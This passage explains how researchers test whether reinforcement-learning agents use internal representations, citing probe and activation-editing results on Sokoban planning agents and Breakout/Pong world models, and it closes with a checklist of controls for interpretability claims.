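To check whether a network uses a property, researchers change the network's activity in a way that should alter the property and see whether the agent acts accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with several probes on their Sokoban agent. The F1 score in the table measures how accurate a probe's predictions are, out of 100.

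| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| The direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| The direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| The next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| The next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second and third probes were fairly accurate, but the matching edits hardly affected the agent. An edit can also fail because it is too crude. Taufeeque and colleagues note that they changed activity at only one square, which may have conflicted with the information at the others.

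### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The best evidence that a network trained by reinforcement learning can form a useful internal representation also comes from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the game board, so most of the information came from the network's own processing. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

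To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They used the probe's weights for a given direction, $w_k$, to change the activity $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The edits marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. In the network's last layer, they made the agent take the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, against 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. They made it push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of cases, against 4.1 per cent for random changes. In the first layer, the box edits succeeded in 56.2 per cent of cases, against 31.5 per cent for random changes.

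The agent also formed sensible plans in some levels unlike those in training, such as levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. These cases are the most similar to the edited boards in Amidar, but Bush and colleagues present them as examples and give no success rate.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a Sokoban network builds its plans. They found 59 channels, each a grid of activity the size of the board, that store future moves. Erasing their contents lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Part of that gap arose because more channels were erased, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent. The weights between the channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the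 game. Strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other separately trained networks.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score or a saliency map, because it links specific network activity to specific actions and includes controls. It does not contradict the findings in Amidar, because the Sokoban agents trained on about 900,000 levels, while the Amidar agents always began from the same position. The Sokoban networks were also recurrent, with a grid of activity that matched the board, and were not Q-networks. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

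### Controls for probes and edits

When a claim rests on probing a network, the control conditions matter as much as the main result. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two networks trained to predict future frames of Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes on the networks explained 81 to 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, while probes on the raw pixels failed completely. The networks had therefore made this information easier to extract. Probes also predicted the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did probes on raw pixels, so that result is not evidence of what the networks had learned.

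Zhang then shifted one network's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts caused larger changes in its predictions, with correlations of at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the network uses these directions. The result does not confirm this, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Comparing these directions with random ones would address this, as would checking whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The networks also only simulate the games, so the results do not show what an agent that plays them would use.

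*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such networks. An edit must start the intended sequence of events without disturbing unrelated information, and its effect must differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at a different target. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that even a successful edit can mislead, because it may push a network into activity that never occurs naturally and trigger pathways that the network does not normally use. The results then appear to confirm a false hypothesis.

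For Amidar, an evaluator could train a probe to predict which segments are coloured, using states from ordinary play, and then apply it to the edited boards. Comparing its accuracy with the agent's play would narrow down the fault:

| Probe on edited boards | Agent on edited boards | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Plays well | The information generalises, and edits to the activity can test whether the agent uses it |
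| Accurate | Plays badly | The information is present, but later layers misuse or ignore it |
| Inaccurate | Plays badly | The representation breaks down, or the probe relied on a cue from the usual route |
| Inaccurate | Plays well | The agent does not need the property, or encodes it in a way the probe cannot read |

The argument from failure omits the case in the second row. The probe should read a late layer, because an early layer may still encode nearly everything on the screen.

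### Checklist for a claim about representation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends matching each claim to the kind of causal evidence behind it. A probe can support a claim that information is present, but a claim that the agent uses it requires an intervention. A report should include:

1. **The exact claim.** Name the variables, the range of states and the layers it covers, and say whether the information is merely present or also used.
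2. **A result that would refute it.** Write this down before running the test.
3. **The test states.** Explain how they were made, whether they are off-policy or unreachable, and what shows that a good player could succeed from them.
4. **Likely shortcuts.** List what correlates with the variable in the agent's own play, and include a test that separates them, such as moving the opponent's paddle away from the ball's height in Pong.
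5. **Results for each edit**, including failures, with the number of separately trained agents.
6. **Baselines for probes.** Compare the probe with ones trained on raw pixels and on an untrained network, and test it on edited states as well as ordinary ones.
7. **Controls for changes to the activity.** Include no change, a random change of the same size and a change aimed at something else. Check that the new activity stays within its normal range and that unrelated behaviour is unaffected.
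8. **For a claim that a representation is missing**, evidence that the later layers are not to blame, such as a probe that fails on the edited states or a network that still fails after its later layers have been retrained on them.
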